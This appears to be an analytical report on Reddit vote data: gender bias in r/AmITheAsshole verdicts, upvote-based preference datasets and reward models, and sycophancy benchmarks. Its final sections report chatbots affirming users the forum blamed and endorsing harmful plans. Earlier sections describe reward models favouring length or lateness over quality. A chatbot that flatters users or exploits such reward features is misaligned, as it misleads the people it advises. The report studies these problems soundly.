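The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of a favourable verdict and the chance of an unfavourable one. The post effect adjusts for each post separately, and the commenter effect does the same for each commenter. The controls include the poster's gender and age, the commenter's gender and age, and the post's topic, length and score. So *a* measures the extra leniency commenters show to posters of their own gender, beyond any general difference between male and female posters or between male and female commenters.

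To convert *a* into percentage points, the researchers averaged the difference between the model's predicted chance of NTA with and without a shared gender. Commenters were 3.18 points more likely to judge a poster NTA if they shared the poster's gender. Age had a smaller effect. NTA became 1.03 points more likely when the ratio of the older person's age to the younger's fell by a factor of 1.5, as when a 20-year-old judges another 20-year-old instead of a 30-year-old. The age effect was weaker among older commenters and was no longer statistically significant at age 38.

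The gender effect seems to come from commenters siding with their own gender in conflicts between men and women. For a subset of 71,887 comments, Hou and colleagues also knew the gender and age of the other person in the conflict. When the poster and that person were of different genders, commenters favoured a poster of their own gender by 5.4 points. When the two were of the same gender, the effect disappeared.

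These figures describe a small and particular group of judges. The method can identify only people who have posted, and 89% of the forum's commenters never have. The final sample of 18,111 is less than 1% of all commenters. Hou and colleagues also excluded the most active judges, those with more than 100 comments. Among people who both post and comment, those who disclosed their gender and age were only slightly more active than the others. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison excludes people who never post. Some users may also lie about themselves.

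Commenters also choose which posts to judge. A man who thinks the forum is unfair to husbands may seek out husbands' posts to defend them. The model would record this as favouring his own gender, although a man assigned the same post might not have defended the husband. The 3.18 points therefore describe well who sides with whom on the forum, but may not predict what would happen if more men joined.

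### Does the forum judge men more harshly?

Researchers have disagreed about whether the poster's gender affects the verdict. Botzer and colleagues found that men were blamed more often, but their evidence comes from two other forums, r/relationships and r/relationship_advice, where the rules require posters to give their gender and age in the title. Because these forums have no verdict codes, the team trained a classifier on comments from r/AmITheAsshole, where it distinguished blame from approval 89% of the time, and applied it to the top comment on each relationship post. On r/relationships, the predicted verdict went against 35% of men and 27% of women. The gap was similar on the other forum.

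The same pattern appears on r/AmITheAsshole itself. In the journal version of their study, Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales (2025) labelled posts by adding up the upvotes for each verdict. The odds of an unfavourable verdict were 2.21 times as high for men as for women. The forum blamed 22% of all posters in the sample, which implies that it blamed roughly 31% of men and 17% of women.

Such a gap can arise without any bias among the judges if men and women post different kinds of stories. Suppose every post describes either a grievance or the poster's own doubtful conduct, and commenters blame 10% of posters in the first group and 50% in the second, whatever their gender. If 80% of women's posts and 50% of men's posts are grievances, commenters will blame 18% of women and 30% of men. The gap disappears when we compare men and women who posted the same kind of story.

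Matching allows that comparison when stories don't fall into neat categories. Betti and colleagues removed the gender codes from the posts and trained a language model to estimate from the remaining text how likely the author was to be a man. During training they randomly swapped words such as "wife" and "husband" so that the model would rely on the situation rather than the vocabulary. They then paired each man's post, where possible, with a woman's post that had a similar estimate, the same broad topic and a similar meaning, by an author within five years of his age. The difference in blame within these pairs is the estimated effect of gender.

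A fairly loose limit on how far two posts could differ in meaning gave 699 pairs, covering 6% of the men's posts. In these pairs, the forum blamed the man more often, by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 10). Under stricter limits, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

Human raters then read 100 of the 699 pairs and judged 63 to be similar. The gap was 3 points in those 63, which was not statistically significant, and 30 points in the rest. Betti and colleagues conclude that poor matches produced the apparent bias, and that the poster's gender doesn't bias the forum, except perhaps in stories about friendship and relationships.

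The evidence shows that differences between men's and women's stories account for much of the original gap, but it does not rule out a small bias. The confidence interval for the 63 similar pairs runs from 10 points in men's favour to 16 points against them, which includes the original gap of about 14 points. The matched posts are also an unusual selection, since most men's posts had no close counterpart by a woman.

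Hou and colleagues' results would predict a small bias against men. Men wrote 20.0% of the comments on men's posts and 18.3% of the comments on women's posts, so about 20% of a male poster's judges share his gender, compared with about 82% of a female poster's. Multiplying this 62-point difference by the 3.18-point effect gives men a disadvantage of about 2 points. That is compatible with everything Betti and colleagues found, but would explain only about a seventh of the original gap. So the forum can treat men slightly worse because most of its judges are women, even though men's choice of stories matters far more.

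### What a balanced jury would change

A simple formula gives the effect of changing the mix of judges. If a group makes up a share *s* of the commenters and a share *t* of the population whose judgment the label should represent, and if its members are *d* points likelier than everyone else to say NTA, then giving the group its proper weight changes the NTA share by

(*t* − *s*) × *d*.

If men made up 50% of the judges instead of 20%, the NTA share on men's posts would rise by 0.30 × 3.18, or about one percentage point. The share on women's posts would fall by about as much, because men would replace some of the judges who favour women. In quarrels between a man and a woman, the man's NTA share would rise more, by about 1.6 points, if the mix of commenters on these posts is the same.

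This calculation assumes that men and women are equally lenient overall. The 3.18 points are only the preference for one's own gender, since the model accounts separately for any general difference between male and female judges. The next table adds such a difference. The 5 points in its last two columns are an assumption.

| Poster | Men's share of comments now | Change in NTA share with half men, if equally lenient overall | If men are 5 points more lenient | If men are 5 points harsher |
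|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 20.0% | +1.0 | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| Woman | 18.3% | −1.0 | +0.6 | −2.6 |

To move the NTA share on men's posts by 5 points, men would have to be more than 13 points more lenient than women in general. A gap that large is possible, and it may vary with the subject. *Moral character and competence judgments of sexual harassers and fraudsters* reports an experiment with invented cases in which women judged wrongdoers more harshly than men did. The difference was clear for sexual harassment but not significant for fraud, so a single correction for gender would not suit every post.

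A shift of a point or two reverses a verdict only when the vote is nearly tied. If 49.5% of the comments on a post say NTA, one more point changes the verdict to NTA, but at 45% the verdict stays the same. Near-ties are uncommon even among controversial posts. Chen and colleagues chose mostly divided dilemmas, and in a quarter of their 135 cases the losing side had at least 45% of the vote. If those cases are spread evenly between 45% and 50%, about seven of the 135 were within one point of a tie. A one-point shift towards NTA would reverse only the perhaps three or four in which YTA was ahead.

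The posts whose verdicts could flip are also the ones where shared gender has the most effect. The model works in log-odds, and the same change in log-odds moves an even split further than a lopsided one. A change that adds 3.18 points to an NTA share of 85% would add nearly 7 points to a share of 50%. So on a near-tied post, a balanced jury might move the result by two points rather than one. Herding could enlarge the shift if the first few commenters lean slightly one way and later ones follow them.

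For any single post, though, correcting the gender balance could do more harm than good. Suppose 28 men and 112 women comment, and opinion is evenly split. Chance variation in who comments typically moves the NTA share by about 4.2 points either way. To give men and women equal influence, a researcher must weight each man's verdict by 2.5 and each woman's by about 0.6, which makes the result only as precise as an unweighted count of about 90 comments. The typical random error grows to 5.3 points, while the correction removes a bias of only one or two points. Over thousands of posts, the random errors average out and the bias does not, so the correction makes more sense for a benchmark's overall score than for individual labels.

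### Nationality, culture and the forum's own outlook

Gender is the easiest characteristic to measure on the forum, but not necessarily the most important. Nationality, religion, class and politics may divide people much more sharply on what adult children owe their parents or who should pay for a wedding. As a hypothetical example, if a group made up 10% of commenters but half of the population of interest, and said NTA 20 percentage points less often than others did, weighting it properly would lower the NTA share by 8 points. A cultural skew could therefore matter several times as much as the gender skew.

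Weighting also can't correct for traits that all the forum's commenters share. The men who comment on r/AmITheAsshole have chosen to spend their time judging strangers' quarrels and have picked up the forum's ideas about boundaries and entitlement, so counting each of them two and a half times doesn't make the sample representative of men in general.

Who is in a crowd may also affect how strongly it herds. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, men were somewhat more likely than women to change their verdict or lose confidence, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high for South Africans as for Australians. The country comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of tests.

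Showing the forum's posts to other people is the best way to see the combined effect of all these differences. Chen and colleagues' participants had to give a first verdict before they saw how the forum had voted, so they serve as a kind of outside panel. They were recruited through the site Prolific, half were men, and their average age was 39. About 39% lived in the United States, 24% in South Africa and 12% in the United Kingdom.

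In the group that saw only the forum's split, about 41% of first verdicts went against the forum's majority, compared with an average of 34% of verdicts on these dilemmas on the forum itself. The 41% is calculated from how often first verdicts weakened after people saw the split: 27.3% of those against the majority, 7.9% of those with it, and 15.9% overall.

The panel's support for the forum's majority verdict was therefore about 7 points lower than the commenters' support. This gap is several times the shift that a balanced mix of men and women would produce, but who the judges were can't explain all of it. The participants read the posts alone, while forum commenters could read one another's comments and may have herded towards the leading verdict. The researchers also assigned dilemmas to participants at random, whereas commenters pick the stories that provoke them.

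A 7-point average difference also doesn't show how many labels the panel would have overturned. It could come from slightly weaker majorities on nearly every dilemma, with hardly any reversals, or from outright disagreement on a few. Most of the dilemmas had divided the forum, so the panel would probably have sided with the majority more often on ordinary posts. Because the participants were paid volunteers fluent in English, they don't represent the public of any country.

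## Upvotes as preference data: the Stanford Human Preferences dataset

Developers also use forum votes to train models, and distorted votes in the training data can change how a model answers.

### From two comments to a reward model

Preference data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the response people preferred marked in each pair. On a forum, the prompt is the post, the responses are two comments under it, and the comment with the higher score counts as preferred. This preference is only inferred, because nobody has to compare the two comments side by side.

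Developers use such pairs to train a reward model, which reads a response and gives it a score. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on training with human feedback, gives the standard formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the reward model's score, and the log-odds that one response is preferred to another equal the difference between their scores. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the labels as well as possible. The developer then trains another model, such as a chatbot, to write responses that score highly. If the reward model gives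 higher scores for a feature that doesn't make responses better, the chatbot learns to produce that feature.

The AI company Anthropic tried this with forum votes on a large scale in 2021. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wanted a cheap first stage of training for reward models, because careful human comparisons are expensive. They made 5.8 million training pairs from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange and 1.1 million from Reddit. (A further 1.4 million came from Wikipedia edits that undid suspected vandalism.)

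They scored each Stack Exchange answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus one point if the asker had accepted it. They paired only answers with different scores. Five upvotes and six upvotes both give 3, so that difference alone creates no pair. On Reddit, they labelled the comment with more upvotes as better. They describe no adjustment for when a comment was posted, so some comments may have been labelled better because they were posted early.

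The Stanford researchers left out r/AmITheAsshole because it overlapped with a dataset of moral judgments that they used later in training. They kept r/relationship_advice, which also deals with personal conflicts.

Models that had gone through the first stage learned more from a small number of careful comparisons. But this depended on also training the model to imitate the better response in each pair. When Askell and colleagues trained on the preferences alone, the benefit disappeared as the number of careful comparisons grew, and the models ended up worse than those that had skipped the first stage. They suspected that these models had learned "trivial" features such as length.

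### The Stanford dataset and its timestamp rule

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, by Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky, contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums. The researchers chose forums where people ask questions and value helpful answers with some objective basis. Two forums on cooking and baking supply a quarter of the pairs. The dataset does not include r/AmITheAsshole. The most similar forum it includes is probably r/changemyview, where people try to argue a poster out of an opinion, and which supplies 11% of the pairs.

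The dataset's main innovation is to include a pair of comments only if the later one has the higher score. Suppose someone asks why their bread won't rise. Comment A, posted at noon, ends up with 40 points, and comment B, posted at one o'clock, ends up with 90. The dataset keeps this pair and marks B as preferred, because A had an extra hour to collect votes and still scored lower. If A had finished with 90 points and B with 40, the dataset would leave the pair out, since A might have scored higher only because more people saw it.

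The dataset's card, the description page that comes with it, also states the rule backwards in one place. The first item in its list of selection criteria requires the winning comment to have appeared no later than the losing one. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the card's introduction explains the rule correctly, and one of the data fields records how many seconds after the losing comment the winning one appeared, a number that is never negative. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) also gives the intended version. Anyone who rebuilt the dataset from the list of criteria would collect the pairs that the rule should exclude.

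An invented example can show how much the rule might help. Suppose the logarithm of a comment's score is the sum of its quality, its head start and luck. The differences in quality and in luck between two comments follow bell curves, and the earlier comment's head start is worth one standard deviation of the difference in quality. The table gives the share of pairs in which the winning comment has the higher quality.

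| Pairs used | Luck varies as much as quality | Luck varies twice as much as quality |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 68% | 63% |
| Only pairs that the earlier comment won | 62% | 60% |
| Only pairs that the later comment won | 88% | 70% |

The Stanford dataset corresponds to the bottom row. When luck and quality vary equally, the rule discards about three quarters of the pairs, and the labels on the rest are much more reliable. The gain is far smaller when luck varies more, as it can under herding.

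*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for the timestamp rule from r/WritingPrompts, where people write stories in response to a suggested idea. The researchers trained small reward models on pairs selected in different ways and tested them all on the same set. Accuracy levelled off at 65% without the rule. With the rule but without their correction for length, it levelled off at 70%, and the model mostly preferred the longer story.

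That isn't a clean test, because the set without the timestamp rule excluded stories with fewer than ten upvotes and the other set did not. The researchers also used the rule to build the test set, which gave an advantage to a model trained on pairs chosen the same way. More reassuringly, their reward models tended to agree with 46 crowdworkers who had not voted on Reddit. The crowdworkers compared new AI-generated stories that a reward model had picked as the best and worst for each prompt, so their agreement shows only that the model can tell apart stories it rates very differently.

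### What the rule cannot correct

The timestamp rule deals with the head start but not with what happens once both comments are on the page. An example on the card concerns someone who had been pulling raspberries apart with tweezers and wanted a quicker way. DagsHub, which hosts a copy of the dataset, gives the times of two comments. One appeared two seconds after the other and won by 340 points to 166. Two seconds is no head start at all, but a few early votes could still have moved either comment up the page and influenced later voters. (Quality may well explain this particular result. The winner suggested an enzyme, while the loser was about how raspberry stains fade.)

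The Stanford researchers cite Muchnik and colleagues' experiment with planted votes and warn that the dataset's labels may differ from what people would choose if they voted without seeing the scores. They also point out that Reddit's users are not representative of the wider population, which the timestamp rule does not correct.

The way posts were collected adds another kind of selection. The dataset draws on the 1,000 highest-scoring posts of all time on each forum, plus similar posts found through Reddit's search. A post needed at least 10 points and a comment at least 2. A comment kept below 2 points by an early downvote is therefore missing from the dataset, even as the less preferred comment in a pair, so the reward model gets no information about its quality. This may matter a good deal, given how badly comments did after a planted downvote in Glenski and Weninger's experiment.

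A single lucky comment can also affect many labels. The researchers collected up to 50 comments per post, which could form 1,225 pairs. If a mediocre comment that arrived last collects the most votes by chance, it wins all 49 of its pairs. Those 49 labels are not independent evidence, because they all depend on the same accident. The card advises limiting the number of pairs from each post, which reduces this problem.

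The card also suggests training only on pairs in which the winner has, for example, at least twice the loser's score. This may favour pairs whose score gaps herding has widened. That is an inference that no source here tests directly, but the invented example above shows how it could happen. Suppose half of the threads have ordinary luck and half have herding strong enough to double the spread of luck. The threads with strong herding then supply 58% of the pairs that the later comment won, and 70% if the researcher keeps only pairs in which the winning margin is at least as large as the head start.

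The labels still get better overall, because large margins also reflect large differences in quality. In the example, the better comment wins in 78% of pairs before this selection and 82% after it. So the advice can be sound even though it favours herded threads. It would do harm if herding were much stronger, or if herding helped some kinds of comment more than others.

The existing tests of score gaps can't settle the question. On r/AskCulinary, the Stanford researchers found that a model trained on at most five pairs per post, each with a score ratio of at least 2, predicted the labels better when the test pair's ratio was below 3.5. But the test labels come from the same kind of votes, so they may contain the same herding.

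Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, did use outside tests in *WorldPM*. They divided Stack Exchange pairs into four groups by the difference in net votes, from 1–2 up to 11 or more, and trained a reward model on each group. All four models performed similarly on most benchmarks. The size of the vote gap therefore seems to matter little on Stack Exchange, but the experiment did not measure how much of each gap came from herding.

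Some researchers also use vote counts to measure how strongly people prefer one comment over another. *VPO* (2024) uses both comments' scores in the Stanford dataset to calculate a target probability for each pair. A comment that gained 200 extra points from herding would then be treated as more strongly preferred, as well as being labeled the winner.

### How exposure gets into the reward

To see what a reward model learns from distorted votes, let q stand for a comment's quality and x for its exposure, meaning all the advantages it gets from its time and place on the page. Suppose that

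log-odds that A beats B = (q(A) − q(B)) + λ × (x(A) − x(B))

where λ (lambda) measures how much exposure matters. The reward model can't see x, because it reads only the text. If nothing in the text were related to exposure, the second term would just be noise. It would make the labels less reliable and squeeze the model's scores closer together, but it wouldn't favour any particular kind of comment.

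In practice the text does reveal something about exposure. A one-line joke takes seconds to write, so it tends to appear early. If t is the exposure one would expect from reading the text, the score that fits the votes best is approximately

r = q + λt

If λ is 0.5 and jokes get one unit more exposure than careful answers, the model scores a joke half a point higher than an equally good careful answer and predicts that people will prefer the joke 62% of the time. More data would not fix this, because it would only make the estimate of q + λt more precise. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to joke more, even though its answers don't appear on a page where being early is an advantage.

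The timestamp rule changes this bias and may reverse it. In the Stanford dataset, the winning comment is always the later one, apart from any ties in time. A model that could tell which comment came later could therefore get nearly every label right without judging helpfulness. The text often contains clues to the order, since late comments can refer to earlier suggestions or begin with "as others have said". Length can also be a clue, because long comments take longer to write.

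Nobody seems to have measured how much reward models rely on such clues. Accuracy on the dataset's own test pairs can't show this, because those pairs follow the same rule. The Stanford researchers released two reward models, both also trained on data from Anthropic. The better one gets 72.8% of the test pairs right, but some of that accuracy may come from recognising late comments. A simple check would be to test the model on pairs posted seconds apart, like the raspberry comments, or on pairs that people had judged in private.

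In the r/WritingPrompts data, the winning story was longer than the losing one in 65% of pairs before Fein and colleagues removed pairs to balance the lengths. Readers may prefer long stories, or long stories may be posted later, so that the timestamp rule selects for them. Balancing the lengths addresses both explanations, but it also removes some real information if readers have good reasons to prefer longer stories.

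Length also affects models trained without the timestamp rule. Early in training, one of Wang and colleagues' models picked the winner 82% of the time when the winner was the longer answer, but only 57% when it was the shorter. As training continued, accuracy rose when the shorter answer had won and stayed about the same when the longer one had. Large amounts of data can therefore correct a crude reliance on length, but not a bias in the votes themselves.

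Distortions in the votes can also pass from one model to the next. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a large judge on 21,000 of the r/WritingPrompts pairs. It agreed with the vote-based labels on 79% of new pairs. They used it to label data for smaller judges, trained story-writing models with those smaller judges, and then had the large judge rate the results. They note that these ratings do not establish how good the writing is. If the votes unfairly favoured some feature, the large judge would probably have learned to favour it too, so its ratings would not reveal that bias in the story-writing models.

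Their results also show that a judge that matches the labels more often isn't necessarily better for training. The small judges that reasoned before answering matched the large judge's labels more often than those that answered at once. But in seven of eight comparisons, story-writing models were rated higher when they were trained with the judges that answered at once.

### Correcting votes with their history

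If exposure distorts votes, one remedy is to estimate its effect and subtract it. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025) do this for Stack Exchange, where researchers can reconstruct the order of the votes, in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*. "Counterfactual" refers to how people would have voted if an answer had appeared elsewhere on the page or had shown different earlier votes.

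They assume that, whenever somebody votes on an answer,

log-odds of an upvote = quality + a × (balance of earlier votes) + b × (relative length) + c / (1 + rank)

The second term represents herding. The last represents position and shrinks from c/2 for the top answer to c/3 for the second and c/11 for the tenth. After fitting these numbers to the votes, the researchers calculate how many upvotes each answer would receive if readers saw it at typical ranks and with typical earlier votes.

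The order of votes can change an answer's estimated quality even when the totals are the same. For example, two answers stay at the same rank and each get three upvotes and three downvotes, but the first gets all its upvotes before its downvotes, while the second gets them alternately. The method estimates a quality of −0.146 for the first and −0.118 for the second. The first answer's later upvotes agreed with the majority at the time, so they count for less, and its downvotes went against the majority, so they count for more. Both estimates are negative, presumably because the method leaves out each answer's first vote, which had no earlier votes to follow.

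In another example, two answers each get three upvotes in the same order, but one is always at the top of the page and the other always below it. The answer lower on the page gets the higher estimate, 0.486 against 0.466, because its upvotes were harder to get. These adjustments are small, but they can change the order of two answers with similar scores.

Liu and colleagues first tested the method on simulated votes, where they knew the true quality of every answer. In all eight communities they report, the method's ranking was closer to the true ranking than a ranking by net votes was. For the politics community, its rank correlation with true quality was 0.49, compared with 0.38 for net votes. However, they generated the votes with the same formula the method assumes, so this test shows only that the method works when its assumptions are true.

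They then tested the method on real votes from 120 Stack Exchange communities. Since nobody knows the true quality of these answers, they used two substitutes for it, which were how positive the comments on an answer were and how helpful OpenAI's model GPT-4o rated it. By either measure, the method beat both net votes and an earlier correction for herding in about three quarters of the communities. But the correlations were low. In the politics community, the method's ranking had a correlation of 0.26 with GPT-4o's ratings, against 0.08 for net votes.

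The two substitutes aren't independent, because GPT-4o also scored the comments and read them before rating the answers. Commenters can also see the votes. The results suggest that the correction goes in the right direction, but having people judge the answers in private would be a better test.

The method also makes the strong assumption that relative length is the only feature of an answer that affects both its earlier votes and the next vote in ways that need correcting. If well-known users attract upvotes both early and later, the method may count their reputation as quality. It also covers only votes that people cast, so it leaves out readers who saw an answer and didn't vote, as well as those who never scrolled far enough to see it.

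The estimates of herding are also uncertain because Liu and colleagues measure herding in a community by how likely voters are to agree with the majority so far, and voters also agree when an answer is obviously good. Several of the high-scoring communities are about mathematics, where a correct proof would win unanimous approval even if everyone voted in private. The politics and philosophy communities score lower on herding but are more sensitive to position, so a correction fitted to one community may be wrong for another.

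None of this would work on the Stanford dataset as it stands, because it gives each comment's final score but not the order of the votes.

### Blind votes on chatbot leaderboards

Another approach is to hide the earlier votes in the first place. The best-known example is the website Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and chooses one or declares a tie. The visitor can't see how anyone else judged those answers, and neither answer has had more time to collect votes. This design removes the early-vote effect and nearly all of the herding. (Some might remain if visitors recognise a popular model by its style.)

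Voter selection remains a problem because visitors choose to come to the site and also choose the questions. They may not resemble the people who will use the models, and they may not check the answers carefully. Wang and colleagues show one case in which the visitor preferred a faulty mathematical argument to a correct one, and another in which the visitor preferred code that wouldn't work.

Style influences these votes as well. Wang and colleagues tested how well reward models could predict Arena votes, with and without taking account of each answer's length and formatting. Including these features raised one large model's accuracy from 62.2% to 64.8%, but made little difference on comparisons by trained annotators who followed written guidelines. The people, the instructions or the quality checks may explain this difference, so it doesn't isolate the effect of voter selection. But the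 Arena result shows that hiding earlier votes is not enough to make votes a pure measure of quality.

Votes of this kind have become commercially valuable. Lambert reports that Arena's annualized revenue reached about $100 million in 2026, about eight months after it began selling comparison tests to companies.

### How much upvote data developers still use

At least one major developer has used forum votes on a larger scale than Anthropic did in 2021. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, then refined them with more carefully collected preferences. They don't describe a timestamp rule. When they added the Stack Exchange stage to Alibaba's process for training its Qwen models, most scores on its internal tests rose, by up to 8 points.

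The researchers also tested Reddit data. In a trial with 800,000 pairs from each site, the reward model trained on Reddit did worse on every benchmark than the one trained on Stack Exchange. It correctly predicted 55.1% of Arena votes, against 62.8% for the Stack Exchange model. The researchers attribute the difference to Stack Exchange's stricter quality control, though the sites also differ in subject matter and writing style.

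Researchers still use the Stanford dataset, but recent results are discouraging. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares several sources of training data and finds that models trained on the Stanford dataset performed worse than the untrained baseline in every model family. Filtering the data by topic or score didn't solve the problem, and the researchers suspect the preference labels. That is plausible, but they also list another possible cause, which is that forum comments don't read like a chatbot's answers, and neither filter would have changed that.

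*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that an automatic check flagged 47.8% of the dataset's labels as possibly wrong, compared with 39.0% in an Anthropic dataset of human comparisons and 3.6% in Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset. If 47.8% of the labels were wrong at random, no model could predict more than about 52% of them, but the Stanford researchers' model predicts 72.8%. The check therefore probably flags many close calls as well as mistakes. It would also tend to miss errors that follow a pattern, such as those caused by a preference for late comments, because a model can learn the pattern and predict the wrong labels.

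Commercial developers now have other sources of preference data. Lambert describes contracts of around $500,000 for human comparisons, as well as tests in which ChatGPT users choose between two answers. Companies rarely publish these data or explain how they collected them, so outsiders can't tell how many still use upvotes. In published work, forum votes serve mainly as a cheap first stage before better data and as a substitute for human judges in areas like fiction that have no answer key.

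## Measuring sycophancy on posts the crowd judged to be in the wrong

People tend to prefer answers that take their side, so a chatbot trained on their preferences may learn to tell users they were right when they weren't. This is one form of social sycophancy, the excessive affirmation of a user's actions, views or self-image. To measure it, researchers need cases where the user was in the wrong, and they have taken many from r/AmITheAsshole.

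### How often models clear a blamed poster

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts that the forum had judged YTA ("you're the asshole"). The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. On average, the models affirmed the poster in 51% of cases.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint with the same title that they used the top comment's verdict as the label, told each model to answer only YTA or NTA ("not the asshole"), and counted NTA as affirmation. A model therefore couldn't blame everybody or nobody. This restriction doesn't seem to have inflated the result, because the average rose to 56% when the models answered freely and OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the replies.

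Some of the affirmed posters are hard to defend. One couldn't find a bin in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. The top commenter replied that parks without bins expect visitors to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable". GPT-4o also cleared a poster who had put up a "do not knock" sign and was annoyed when a courier left food without knocking.

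The human baseline for these posts is 0% only because the researchers chose posts with a YTA label. Even if a quarter of the commenters on a post had taken the poster's side by writing NTA, that post would still add nothing to the baseline.

A rate of 51% does not by itself prove flattery, since a model that flipped a coin would clear half of the posters. Telling flattery from guessing also requires knowing how often the model blames posters whom the forum cleared. If a model wrongly clears 51% of the posters the forum blamed, it is guessing if it also wrongly blames 51% of those the forum cleared, but it leans towards the user if it wrongly blames only 5%. The preprint lists a balanced set of 4,000 posts, but the published result covers only the 2,000 with a YTA label.

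### Why wrong labels make models look worse

Cheng and colleagues describe these posts as having a clear human consensus. But each label comes from a single comment, and they mention no minimum share of YTA verdicts. A post that divided the forum almost evenly could therefore be in the set.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a second study by much of the same team, also uses 2,000 YTA posts. At least one label among its examples looks doubtful. The poster had called their mother a hypocrite for blocking the wifi. The human comment printed as the good example begins "While I wouldn't say you are an Asshole", then says that parents make the rules. The sycophantic example next to it is a model's answer of NTA. One hand-picked case doesn't give an error rate, but it shows how a model can be marked sycophantic for agreeing with the human it is compared with.

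In a test with both YTA and NTA posts, wrong labels can make a model look either too lenient or too harsh. Every post in this test is labeled YTA, so a model that correctly answers NTA to a mislabeled post is counted as sycophantic.

It is possible to put a limit on the damage. Suppose that 10 labels in 100 were wrong and that the models affirmed all 10 of those posters. They affirmed 51 posters altogether, so they also affirmed 41 of the 90 who really were in the wrong, which is about 46%. In general, if *e* is the share of wrong labels, the rate on the correctly labelled posts is at least

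(0.51 − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

The table's last column gives the forum-wide error rate that would produce each share of wrong YTA labels if the forum were equally likely to misjudge an innocent poster and a guilty one.

| Share of YTA labels that are wrong | Lowest possible affirmation rate on the other posts | Error rate across the forum |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51% | 0% |
| 10% | 46% | 2% |
| 20% | 39% | 4% |
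| 30% | 30% | 6% |
| 40% | 18% | 8% |
| 51% | 0% | 10% |

The numbers in the last column are small because the forum clears most posters. In the bot's log, 72% of verdicts are NTA and 16% are YTA, so among 1,000 posts with one of these two verdicts, about 182 have a YTA label. If 848 of the 1,000 posters were innocent and the forum wrongly blamed 4.3% of them, 36 innocent posters would get a YTA label. That is a fifth of the YTA labels, even though the forum would have judged nearly 96% of posts correctly.

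Completely overturning the finding would require 51% of the YTA labels to be wrong and the models to have spotted every error. Bringing the rate on the correctly labeled posts down to 10% would still require about 46% of the YTA labels to be wrong. But an error rate of 9% or 10% across the whole forum could be enough to produce that many wrong YTA labels.

The real share of wrong labels is probably much lower, though. Readers hear only the poster's account, so their mistakes should mostly favour the poster, and when they still condemn the poster, they usually have good grounds. The preprint's posts also come from a collection published in 2020, and the forum cleared fewer posters in 2018 and 2019 than in the log. With more genuine YTA verdicts, the same number of mistakes would make up a smaller share of all YTA verdicts.

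The limit also assumes that the models affirmed every poster the crowd wrongly blamed. If they affirmed those posters no more often than the others, the errors wouldn't change the rate. These models probably cleared many people who had behaved badly, but the true rate was probably somewhat below 51%.

Asking other people to judge the same posts would give better evidence. Cheng and colleagues collected judgments from online crowdworkers and report that the result holds with this alternative baseline. The article gives no figures for the check and refers readers to its supplement for details. The most useful figure would be the share of posters whom a majority of the crowdworkers cleared, because it could replace the guessed values of *e* in the table.

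Label errors matter more for models with low scores. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a model that judges every case correctly will score 10%, not 0%. A model that scores 15% might be affirming fewer than 6% of the posters who were really at fault. Ranking such models on differences of a few points would be unwise, and training a model to score 0% would teach it to blame posters who weren't at fault.

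Researchers already train models on these data. In one experiment in *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues trained a small Llama model to prefer replies that didn't affirm the user wherever the human comment hadn't. Its rate of emotional validation on YTA posts fell from 58 percentage points above that of the top comments to about the same level. If any of the top comments wrongly condemned a poster, the model was trained not to affirm that poster either.

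### Advice questions and harmful actions

Two other tests in the *Science* paper don't use the forum's verdicts. In the first, both people and the models answered 3,027 requests for personal advice. The human answers affirmed what the asker had done or planned to do in 39% of cases, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often. In the second, the models responded to 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as a plan to lie about having already sent documents. They endorsed the action in 47% of cases.

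The paper's best-known figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans do, seems to mean percentage points, because it matches the average of the three differences (48, 51 and 47). Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes the models as 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm the user, which is a different claim. On the advice questions, the rate was 39% for humans and 87% for the models, which would make the models more than twice as likely to affirm the user. Only the advice questions compare the models with a measured human rate, since the other two differences use a baseline of zero.

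Both tests also leave out most of the replies. GPT-4o sorted each reply as explicitly endorsing the action, explicitly not endorsing it, implicitly endorsing it or neutral, and the main results count only the first two groups. For the median model, those groups contained 885 replies to the advice questions and 1,432 to the harmful statements. The 47% therefore describes only about a fifth of the statements. A typical model explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of all the statements and took no clear position on most of them.

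Leaving these replies out was reasonable, because two trained students who labelled a sample by hand agreed on only 49% of replies when they used all four categories, but on 84% when they used only the two explicit ones. In one alternative count, Cheng and colleagues divided explicit endorsements by all replies. Most models still endorsed the user more often than humans did, but two small ones, from Mistral and Alibaba, fell below the human rate on the advice questions.

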